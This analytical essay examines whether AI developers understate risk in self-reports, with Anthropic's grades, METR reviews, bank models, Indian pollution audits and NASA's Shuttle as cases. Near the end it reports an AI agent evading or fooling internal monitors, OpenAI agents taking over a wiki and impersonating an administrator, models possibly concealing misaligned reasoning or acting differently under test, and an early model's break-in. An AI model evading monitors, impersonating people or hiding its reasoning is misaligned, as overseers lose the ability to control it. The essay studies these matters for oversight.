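Words such as "low" are even harder to interpret when an argument multiplies the quantities they describe. Anthropic's August case on misalignment multiplies a probability, an expected harm and a fraction left unmitigated, and grades them with such words. Two "low" factors multiply to 1% if "low" means 10%, but to 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%, so a reader who accepts the argument could still be unsure of the result by a factor of 100.

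Developers can fairly reply that a precise number, such as "0.0137%", would suggest knowledge that nobody has. That objection doesn't apply to a range such as "probably between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000", which expresses more uncertainty than "very low" does.

### A grade that rose because of uncertainty

Uncertainty can lead a developer to report a higher risk rather than a lower one, as when Anthropic raised its misalignment grade from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the company's claims implied a very low risk, but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The two accounts are compatible, because the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt how well it understood its models.

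The change makes sense if the grade is meant to track the mean. Suppose the incidents left Anthropic's median estimate at 1 in 10,000 but widened its uncertainty from a factor of three to a factor of ten. Its mean would rise from 1.8 to 14 in 10,000, but a company that graded by the median would have no reason to change its grade. Mowshowitz disputes several of the claims but strongly agrees with the change. He would have called the overall risk "low" even if he had accepted nearly all of those claims.

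Anthropic had less freedom than this suggests, since its "low" grade for engineered misalignment already ruled out a lower total. "Very low" would also have been awkward to defend because the incidents were public by then, and the worse grade didn't require the company to stop anything. Anthropic could still have said that the evidence was too unclear to justify a change, but it chose the worse grade instead.

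In February, Anthropic graded the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low" and added that the uncertainty was substantial. In August, its uncertainty about misalignment changed the grade itself. A reader who sees "low" in both cases can't tell whether the grade already accounts for the company's uncertainty.

### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

A threshold converts a range into a yes or a no, and a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerned this conversion. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the test in August was whether AI progress had become twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up.

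In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what it contained. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

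The public and private statements are consistent. Suppose the estimate was 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the true factor exceeded 2 would be about 46%. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was probably too high, and the best figure was 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%. "Not yet" is more likely to be right in both cases, but few readers would guess that it had a roughly 25% to 46% chance of being wrong.

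By METR's standard, the public wording made the threshold look more distant than the evidence did. METR's November finding that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold is close to what Anthropic had written privately. The company's staff therefore seem to have read the evidence much as the outsiders did, but the public version left out their doubt. Leaving out doubt is a different problem from motivated reasoning and is easier to fix.

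METR also estimated the speed-up itself and reached widely different answers from the same evidence. Lorica adds that the figure falls when the analysis includes other companies' models.

| Estimated speed-up | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of benchmark scores |
| 1.4 | The same kind of analysis with other companies' models included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are |
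| About 2 | The overall judgement of most of METR's team |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for errors in each model's score, so it is narrower than METR's real uncertainty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that the team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure is not comparable with METR's, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

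These estimates can't show that the August statement was wrong, because they describe October and the August report covered models as of mid-July. They also depend on the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for part of that period, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping before October 2025, the comparison understates how much faster progress is than it would have been without AI.

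Whether a speed-up crosses a threshold can also depend on how much of it is attributed to AI. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.8. A company could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, even though a critic would be right that the pace had doubled mainly because of AI. The test in Anthropic's policy is whether the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the cause, which favours the critic's reading.

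Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's findings. "At least 1.5", "not yet 2" and "roughly 2" could all describe the same estimate. Journalists drop the range too, and not always to the developer's advantage. AP (2026) summarised METR's findings by saying that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier.

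### Who has to prove what

Whether a threshold counts as crossed depends on how sure the developer must be. Suppose the threshold is a speed-up of 2, and the estimated speed-up rises by 0.1 a month, again with a standard deviation of 0.3. A company that declares the threshold crossed as soon as it can't rule out a crossing with 95% confidence will do so when its estimate reaches about 1.5. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will declare it five months later, when its estimate reaches 2. One that waits until it is 95% sure will take another five months, by which time its estimate will be about 2.5.

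| Standard for declaring a doubling | Estimate that triggers it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Can't rule it out with 95% confidence | 1.5 | None |
| More likely than not | 2.0 | 5 months |
| 95% sure | 2.5 | 10 months |

All three companies have the same evidence, and none of them is lying. Ten months is a long time in an industry where a developer may release several generations of models in a year.

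OpenAI used the most cautious of these standards in August, when it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's "not yet" the same month fits a more-likely-than-not standard better, since Anthropic privately thought a doubling was plausible. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a model that can break into computers is an immediate danger, while faster research mostly signals later danger. But METR calls the doubling an early warning threshold, and requiring odds above 50% makes the warning later than it could be.

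A standard that triggers on slight doubt will often flag harmless models, and a company that has to respond every time will be tempted to abandon the threshold. When Anthropic overhauled its policy in February, one reason it gave was the difficulty of establishing whether models had crossed its thresholds. A developer could avoid some of this trouble by stating its standard of proof before it has the results, and by planning a mild response, such as extra monitoring, for models that only might have crossed a threshold.

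### Thresholds whose wording changes

A developer can also change the threshold it measures its models against. Under an older version of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale up. By 2026, the two tests were whether a model could replace all of the company's researchers and whether it could double the pace of progress.

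Replacing every researcher is clearly harder than replacing a junior one, so that half of the threshold became harder to reach. Anthropic made the other half more exact by setting a number, and without that number the dispute over the August statement would not have been possible. A company could have kept denying "dramatic acceleration" at almost any speed, but METR could compare a factor of 2 with a calculation of 1.97.

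METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless went back to the older phrase in November. On her reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

In April, Anthropic clarified its definition of the doubling, saying that readers had found the language unclear and that the change did not significantly alter the substance. The policy kept changing, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report and less than five months after version 3.0. The company did not hide the changes, since the August report has sections on the updated thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons.

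Mowshowitz finds the new wording on research harder to follow but acceptable. He is more worried about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts that this is the main danger, but a model might also help an attacker in other ways. Under the narrower wording, a developer could more easily conclude that such a model had not crossed the threshold.

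He no longer takes any frontier developer's thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model stays below it but is obviously dangerous. On this view, the developer decides by overall judgement, and the threshold mostly reflects that decision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far, but he still wants them to honour thresholds they now consider silly, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count.

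The strongest argument for letting developers change their thresholds is that nobody can write a good threshold for technology that doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz agrees that companies must be able to relax a rule, since they would otherwise write only weak ones. Outsiders could still check whether a change was convenient if the developer stated, for each reworded threshold, whether its current models would have crossed the old version. The change would be harmless for now if the result were the same under both wordings, but if the models would have crossed only the old one, readers would know to look closely at the developer's reasons.

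### Tests that no longer measure anything

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it can't measure further improvement. If the hardest task in a test takes a person eight hours, a model that can do eight-hour tasks and one that can do eighty-hour tasks may both score 100%. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a perfect score shows only that the ability is at least as great as the test can measure.

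According to METR, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated in its February report. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of its internal Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly available models, concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

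A developer could treat a perfect score as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold, so saturation doesn't automatically produce a low estimate. But once the tests can no longer show whether the model has crossed it, the decision depends on surveys and executives' impressions, which the developer's interests can influence more easily.

The remaining measures can also conflict. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, its own version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI. On that index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic built the model for internal work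 and may not have given it a full set of general skills. Someone could therefore play down the model or sound an alarm about it by choosing which result to cite.

In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which are measures that shift before a change is obvious in finished models. The private August report contained such indicators, including the one that gave 1.97. They give earlier warning than a saturated test, but they require a forecast, and the developer has to decide how far to trust that forecast.

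In November, Anthropic relied on a forecast to reach the less convenient answer about the doubling threshold. It had written in an amendment to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a further amendment on November 10 it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

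Anthropic could have kept saying "not yet" if it had considered only what it could observe in its released models. The declaration was also potentially expensive, because the company's policy requires delays only for models that could double the pace of progress. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's November 30 announcement that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. However, METR had published its findings five days before the determination, and a company selling shares takes a legal risk if it leaves out something important. Anthropic may have been inclined to be candid, but by November it also had less to gain from waiting.

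## What happened when other industries estimated their own risks

Judging whether self-reported estimates are generally too low requires more than one company's handling of one threshold. Banks, polluting factories and NASA offer better evidence because outsiders could later compare the reported figures with losses, new measurements or a fuller analysis.

### Banks whose models set their own costs

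A bank has to fund part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Under the international Basel standards, large banks may use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. A lower risk estimate lowers the requirement, so a bank that understates its risk saves money immediately.

The key estimate for trading is *value at risk*. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often 16 large American, Canadian and European banks lost more than the value at risk they had reported between 2002 and 2013.

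A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 0.63 breaches per quarter. The average across 497 quarterly records was 0.54, so banks did not appear to understate their risk on average. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once.

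If a bank short of capital takes bigger gambles, that alone shouldn't cause more breaches, because an honestly estimated limit would rise too. A better objection is that some banks' models may have failed in the 2008 crisis just as their capital shrank. Begley and colleagues tested this using a threshold in the rules. A bank with five breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement than a bank with four. Once it has crossed that threshold and incurred much of the penalty, it has less reason to avoid another breach. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank's model is unlikely to get much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, though some banks may have kept breaching because they hadn't yet fixed the cause.

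The penalty was also weak. Regulators multiply a bank's ten-day value at risk by 3 to set its capital requirement, and raise the multiplier to 4 after ten breaches in a year. Suppose a bank's true figure is $100 million and it reports $70 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will breach its limit about 13 times a year and incur the full penalty. It must then hold $280 million of capital, less than the $300 million required had it reported honestly. The regulator is almost certain to notice, but the bank still benefits unless the extra scrutiny costs more than the bank saves by holding less capital.

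Loans allow a cleaner comparison, because several banks often lend to the same firm and each has to estimate the firm's chance of defaulting within a year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 45 German banks that switched to model-based capital rules in stages from 2007. During the switch, a firm could have loans from two banks, only one of which used its estimate to determine its capital requirement. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

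The banks' estimates were also less accurate when they set the capital requirement. For those loans, banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8%, but the actual rate in each year from 2008 to 2012 was between 2.1% and 3.0%. For loans whose capital requirement didn't depend on the estimate, the same banks predicted 2.6%, and the actual rate was between 1.9% and 2.6%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed about €35 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on the loans they had rated safer (8.8% on average, against 7.9%), so whoever set the interest rates seems to have known about the risk.

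This bias could have arisen without anyone falsifying a figure. Banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, but their estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were worse than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made their models less reliable. For example, a loan officer with a bad feeling about a borrower had less reason to record it. The bias appeared even though supervisors had examined and approved each model before a bank could use it to set capital.

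American data show a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates of the probability of default on large loans that several banks had made jointly. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point less in their capital ratio. The typical estimate was 0.7%.

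These comparisons are between banks and don't check the estimates against actual defaults, so they can't show which bank was right. But Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they followed individual banks over time, so the explanation can't just be that well-capitalised banks are always more pessimistic. Poorly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their own loans, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their risk estimates. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same main results.

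### Auditors paid by the polluter

Hiring an outsider to make the estimate doesn't necessarily help, because the outsider may want to be hired again. The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants.

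About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers took measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Many auditors had probably measured nothing. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost around 40,000.

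The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings.

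Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show which mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Results from one Indian state also may not hold elsewhere. But the old system already threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licences and limited how long they could serve one plant, and those rules had achieved little while the plant chose and paid its auditor.

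### The Space Shuttle

Trading losses and pollution readings are frequent. Space Shuttle disasters were much rarer, so NASA's estimates of their likelihood are a closer parallel to estimates of catastrophic risk from AI.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated why the Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at around 1 in 100. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose one.

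The estimates for the main engines also varied with the estimator's position.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA's management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Managers defended their optimism partly by rejecting the failure record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the kind that later destroyed Challenger, and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring that below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They said they relied on engineering judgement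 instead of numerical probabilities, although their own engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100.

Safety standards slipped too. NASA seems at first to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. It also began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman allowed that cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but objected that NASA didn't know whether they did. An AI developer that rewords a threshold as its models approach it may also be right to do so, but outsiders will have the same difficulty telling.

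Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure, without choosing between them. They may have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety so that the government would keep funding it, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they had hardly talked to their engineers.

Decades later, NASA recalculated the risk of the early shuttle flights using what it had learned since. It put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The recalculation comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which concluded that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed its main causes.

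By this standard, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about eight, and the managers by a factor of about 8,000. The recalculation may be somewhat pessimistic, since the analysts knew how two Shuttles had been lost. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, NASA would have had only about a 12% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before Challenger. But even without the recalculation, the managers' figure is not credible. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, and at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

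### Low estimates that nobody's interests explain

Benjamin and colleagues also calculated the risk estimate that a detailed analysis would have produced just before Challenger if it had included only the dangers people then understood. The true risk was about five times higher, so an assessor with no stake would also have reported too low a figure. That part of the managers' error doesn't count as understatement in the sense used here, because the evidence for a higher estimate didn't yet exist. The remaining error was still a factor of well over a thousand.

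Other rockets had hidden risks of varying size. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, at first failed about ten times as often as their known risks implied. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas, whose developers were in less of a hurry, and about one for Delta, which improved on an earlier design and reused it. Frontier AI resembles Soyuz more than Delta, though three examples can't establish a rule. The total risk of a launch system typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that a failure revealed. AI developers replace their models within months, so they may never get far past the dangerous early period.

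Risk analysts can also make honest mistakes about what to model. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, point out that analysts typically model a mature rocket, one whose early faults engineers have already removed. Early flights therefore fail more often than predicted. Studies of the Shuttle remained too optimistic even after Challenger, when NASA had every reason to be careful. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, blame much of this on analysts who calculated how often components fail but left out human mistakes. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left its satellite in a useless orbit because nobody noticed that someone had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software.

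Nuclear power may be another case. The first full risk study of American reactors put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. If the study's figure had applied to reactors worldwide, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. But two of the three happened outside the United States, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so this is weak evidence that the study was wrong about the reactors it covered.

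### When estimates come out too high

Commercial weather forecasters have tended to overstate the chance of rain. People blame the forecaster when they get soaked without warning, but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella on a dry day. Suppose a missed storm loses a forecaster nine times as much goodwill as a false alarm. If the forecaster can say only "rain" or "dry", saying "rain" whenever the chance is above 10% keeps the most goodwill.

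A commercial interest can push a risk estimate up as easily as down. An AI developer would tend to overestimate risk if missing a danger hurt it more than a false alarm did. But a weather forecaster who misses a storm faces the consequences the next day. A developer that misses a small chance of catastrophe will probably never face any, while a false alarm could delay its model this month.

Banks have also overestimated their risks. From 2002 to 2006, the banks that Begley and colleagues studied had 0.09 breaches a quarter, about a seventh of what their models predicted. Calm markets may be the reason, since a model based on rougher years will predict bigger losses than occur in calm ones. In Germany, estimates that didn't affect capital requirements slightly overpredicted defaults in most years. Gujarat's auditors also sometimes made a plant look dirtier than it was. The engineers found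 more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because the auditors could save money by writing down a figure just under the limit instead of measuring.

### When the bias appears

Comparisons within one organisation are the most informative, because its people and expertise stay roughly the same while the incentive or the checking changes. They suggest that three conditions matter: the estimate determines a cost to the organisation, outsiders can't easily check the estimate, and the estimator chooses the method.

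The German banks show the effect of cost most clearly. They produced accurate or even cautious estimates for loans where the estimate didn't affect their capital. The bias was worse at banks with less capital to spare and at banks where lending was a larger part of the business.

Estimates were less biased where somebody could check them. In the American data, the link between low capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, which outsiders know more about. The German bias was smaller for firms rated by an outside agency, though very few firms were.

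NASA showed a similar contrast between its work on the Shuttle's engines and on its flight software. A separate group tested the software as a demanding customer would and treated every error it found as serious. Feynman saw no sign there of the slipping standards he had found in the engine work. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they were expensive and the software had a good record.

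The more freedom an organization has over its method, the more it can understate its risk. Some German banks estimated only the chance of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose, and the problems were much more pronounced in the second group. The trading banks normally reported more risk after markets had been volatile, but the increase was smaller when a bank was short of capital, as one would expect if banks used their discretion over volatility assumptions to keep the figure down. NASA's managers had the most freedom, since they could dismiss the record of earlier rockets altogether.

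A company's risk estimate is biased toward whichever answer costs it less, and weak checks and a free choice of method determine how large that bias can be. These three conditions don't guarantee a low estimate. All were present to some degree at the trading banks before 2007, yet the banks reported risks that were too high.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI developers choose their own methods, and outsiders can't easily check the results. But the consequences for the company differ, because finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold can delay it, while a worse risk grade often requires no action. The evidence from other industries therefore gives more reason to suspect understated risk in threshold findings than in grades. Anthropic raised its misalignment grade in August 2026, which is consistent with this.

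AI developers' bias would probably also take a different form from banks'. Each small reduction in a bank's risk estimate slightly lowers the capital it must hold, so the bank has a reason to understate all of its estimates. A developer gains mainly by staying below a threshold, as Gujarat's plants did, so biased findings should cluster just below it. Anthropic's private August estimate of its research speed-up was just under the threshold of 2, where a biased estimate would fall, but an honest one could fall there too. Outsiders would need dozens of such estimates to see a cluster.

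The largest difference is that banks and auditors have frequent outcomes to compare with their reports, but there are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe. Begley and colleagues could expect two or three breaches a year from each bank, even one with a perfect model. Behn and colleagues had tens of thousands of loans. Nobody can apply their methods to a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

The lack of outcomes to check estimates against could also make the bias worse. German banks had to validate their models every year and adjust them if defaults didn't match the predictions, and their estimates were still 22% to 29% lower when capital was at stake. NASA's managers had far fewer failures to correct them, and their estimate of the Shuttle's risk was about a thousand times lower than their engineers'. Rare outcomes may allow much larger errors, but the Shuttle is one case, and Feynman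 examined it only because a Shuttle had exploded. A presidential commission would not have investigated an agency with sensible estimates and no disaster.

Many employees of AI developers openly fear the technology, whereas few bank employees have comparable fears about their bank's trading. This fear might help keep developers from understating the risk, but only if the employees' views reach the people who write the report. NASA also had worried engineers, and their much higher risk estimates did not change the official one.

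Minor failures can provide some evidence of risk when there are no catastrophes to learn from. Feynman argued that if the risk of a disaster isn't tiny, near misses should appear after a reasonable number of flights. They had appeared on earlier Shuttle flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody understood the seals. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic did the opposite of the Shuttle officials and raised its misalignment grade.

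Some of these methods don't require a catastrophe. Several developers and outside evaluators could estimate the risk from the same model, as American banks did for the same borrower. Researchers could then check whether the model's owner repeatedly gave the lowest estimate. They could also check whether a developer's estimates changed when a new rule attached negative consequences to them, as the German reform did.

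Gujarat's system would be easier to copy. A regulator could assign reviewers to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team could check whether a model really failed to help with a pathogen, much as the engineers remeasured the smoke. It could not remeasure a probability of catastrophe, so the step from test results to risk would still be the hardest part of the developer's judgement to check.

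## What outside checks of AI developers' risk reports have found

An outside reviewer can read a developer's evidence and decide whether it supports the developer's grade, but can't measure the probability of a catastrophe. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The table compares five of their conclusions.

| What Anthropic assessed | Anthropic's grade | METR on the grade | METR on the argument |
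|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (reviewed October 2025) | Very low, but not fully negligible | Agreed | Mostly sound, sometimes overconfident |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (reviewed March 2026) | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several claims weak without more testing |
| Automated research, February report (reviewed May 2026) | Very low | Agreed | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion |
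| Misalignment, August report (reviewed October 2026) | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August report (reviewed November 2026) | Low | Agreed | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed already |

METR accepted the grade all five times, but its reasons were often different from Anthropic's.

### Why METR agreed

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first such report, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR agreed that each of the nine pathways in the report added little risk. Its main concern was that Claude Opus 4 might do significant misaligned reasoning by something like instinct, without writing it down, in which case Anthropic's tests would miss it. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limits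 of Opus 4's abilities.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses each of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. METR fully agreed that five of the eight pathways in Anthropic's report added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about the more basic claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

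METR had two major objections to the report. Opus 4.6 might have recognised that Anthropic was testing it and behaved better as a result, and Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities beyond a small staff survey. METR said it would have been less confident in the grade if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR relied even more on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It accepted "very low" as the risk from automated research, even though it found the company's case inadequate. Anthropic revised its section on automated research, but in an updated review METR still found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the misalignment risk was low, mainly because of current models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment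 training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Weeks of uneventful public use reassured METR, but most of those weeks came after Anthropic had graded Opus 4.6. METR's agreement therefore suggests that the grades were right, though it is weaker evidence that Anthropic had good reason to assign them at the time.

The lack of incidents was also less reassuring than it seemed, because nobody had yet noticed the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was accurate, since it was about public use. But in its review of the pilot, METR had advised Anthropic to work harder at gathering and documenting incidents, so that finding none would be more convincing.

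The models' limited abilities are a better reason for a low grade, but this reason weakens with each new model. Public use also gives no evidence about a model that a company keeps for its own staff, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The agreement is also less precise than it looks, because verbal risk grades are vague. METR's pilot review calls the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed findings, apparently with the same meaning.

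Published reviews can also leave out disagreements that the reviewer and developer have already settled. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems between the drafts. Such fixes are a benefit of review, but someone who read only the final documents would think the company's first draft was better than it was. In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and recommended that readers refer to the review of the original.

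### METR's assessment of four companies

In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risk of *rogue deployment*, in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. It covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16. METR assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing the companies' published arguments, so the assessment doesn't directly test whether their own estimates were too low.

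METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's safeguards by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, since they do much of their planning in text that monitors can read. Anthropic's safety therefore depended more on its models' inability to plan in secret than on the strength of its monitors.

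OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on July 21. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

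These findings show weaknesses in safeguards, but to show that a company had understated its risk, we would also need to know how strong it had said those safeguards were. Cotra (2026), giving her own views rather than METR's, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are generally too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions.

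Companies can also keep quiet about incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some posed as an administrator, using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place of the identical-looking Latin one. OpenAI announced the incident in September 2026 but seems to have known about it for many months. If so, readers of its earlier safety statements lacked evidence that the company already had.

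All five rows of the table concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes detailed arguments and lets METR criticise them. Outsiders can't catch a developer understating a grade it hasn't published. The length of METR's criticisms therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's estimates are worse than those of companies that have told outsiders less.

### Errors that came to light later

Outsiders can also check whether the mistakes in a company's risk assessments made the risk look lower or higher. The table lists five mistakes that Anthropic or METR found.

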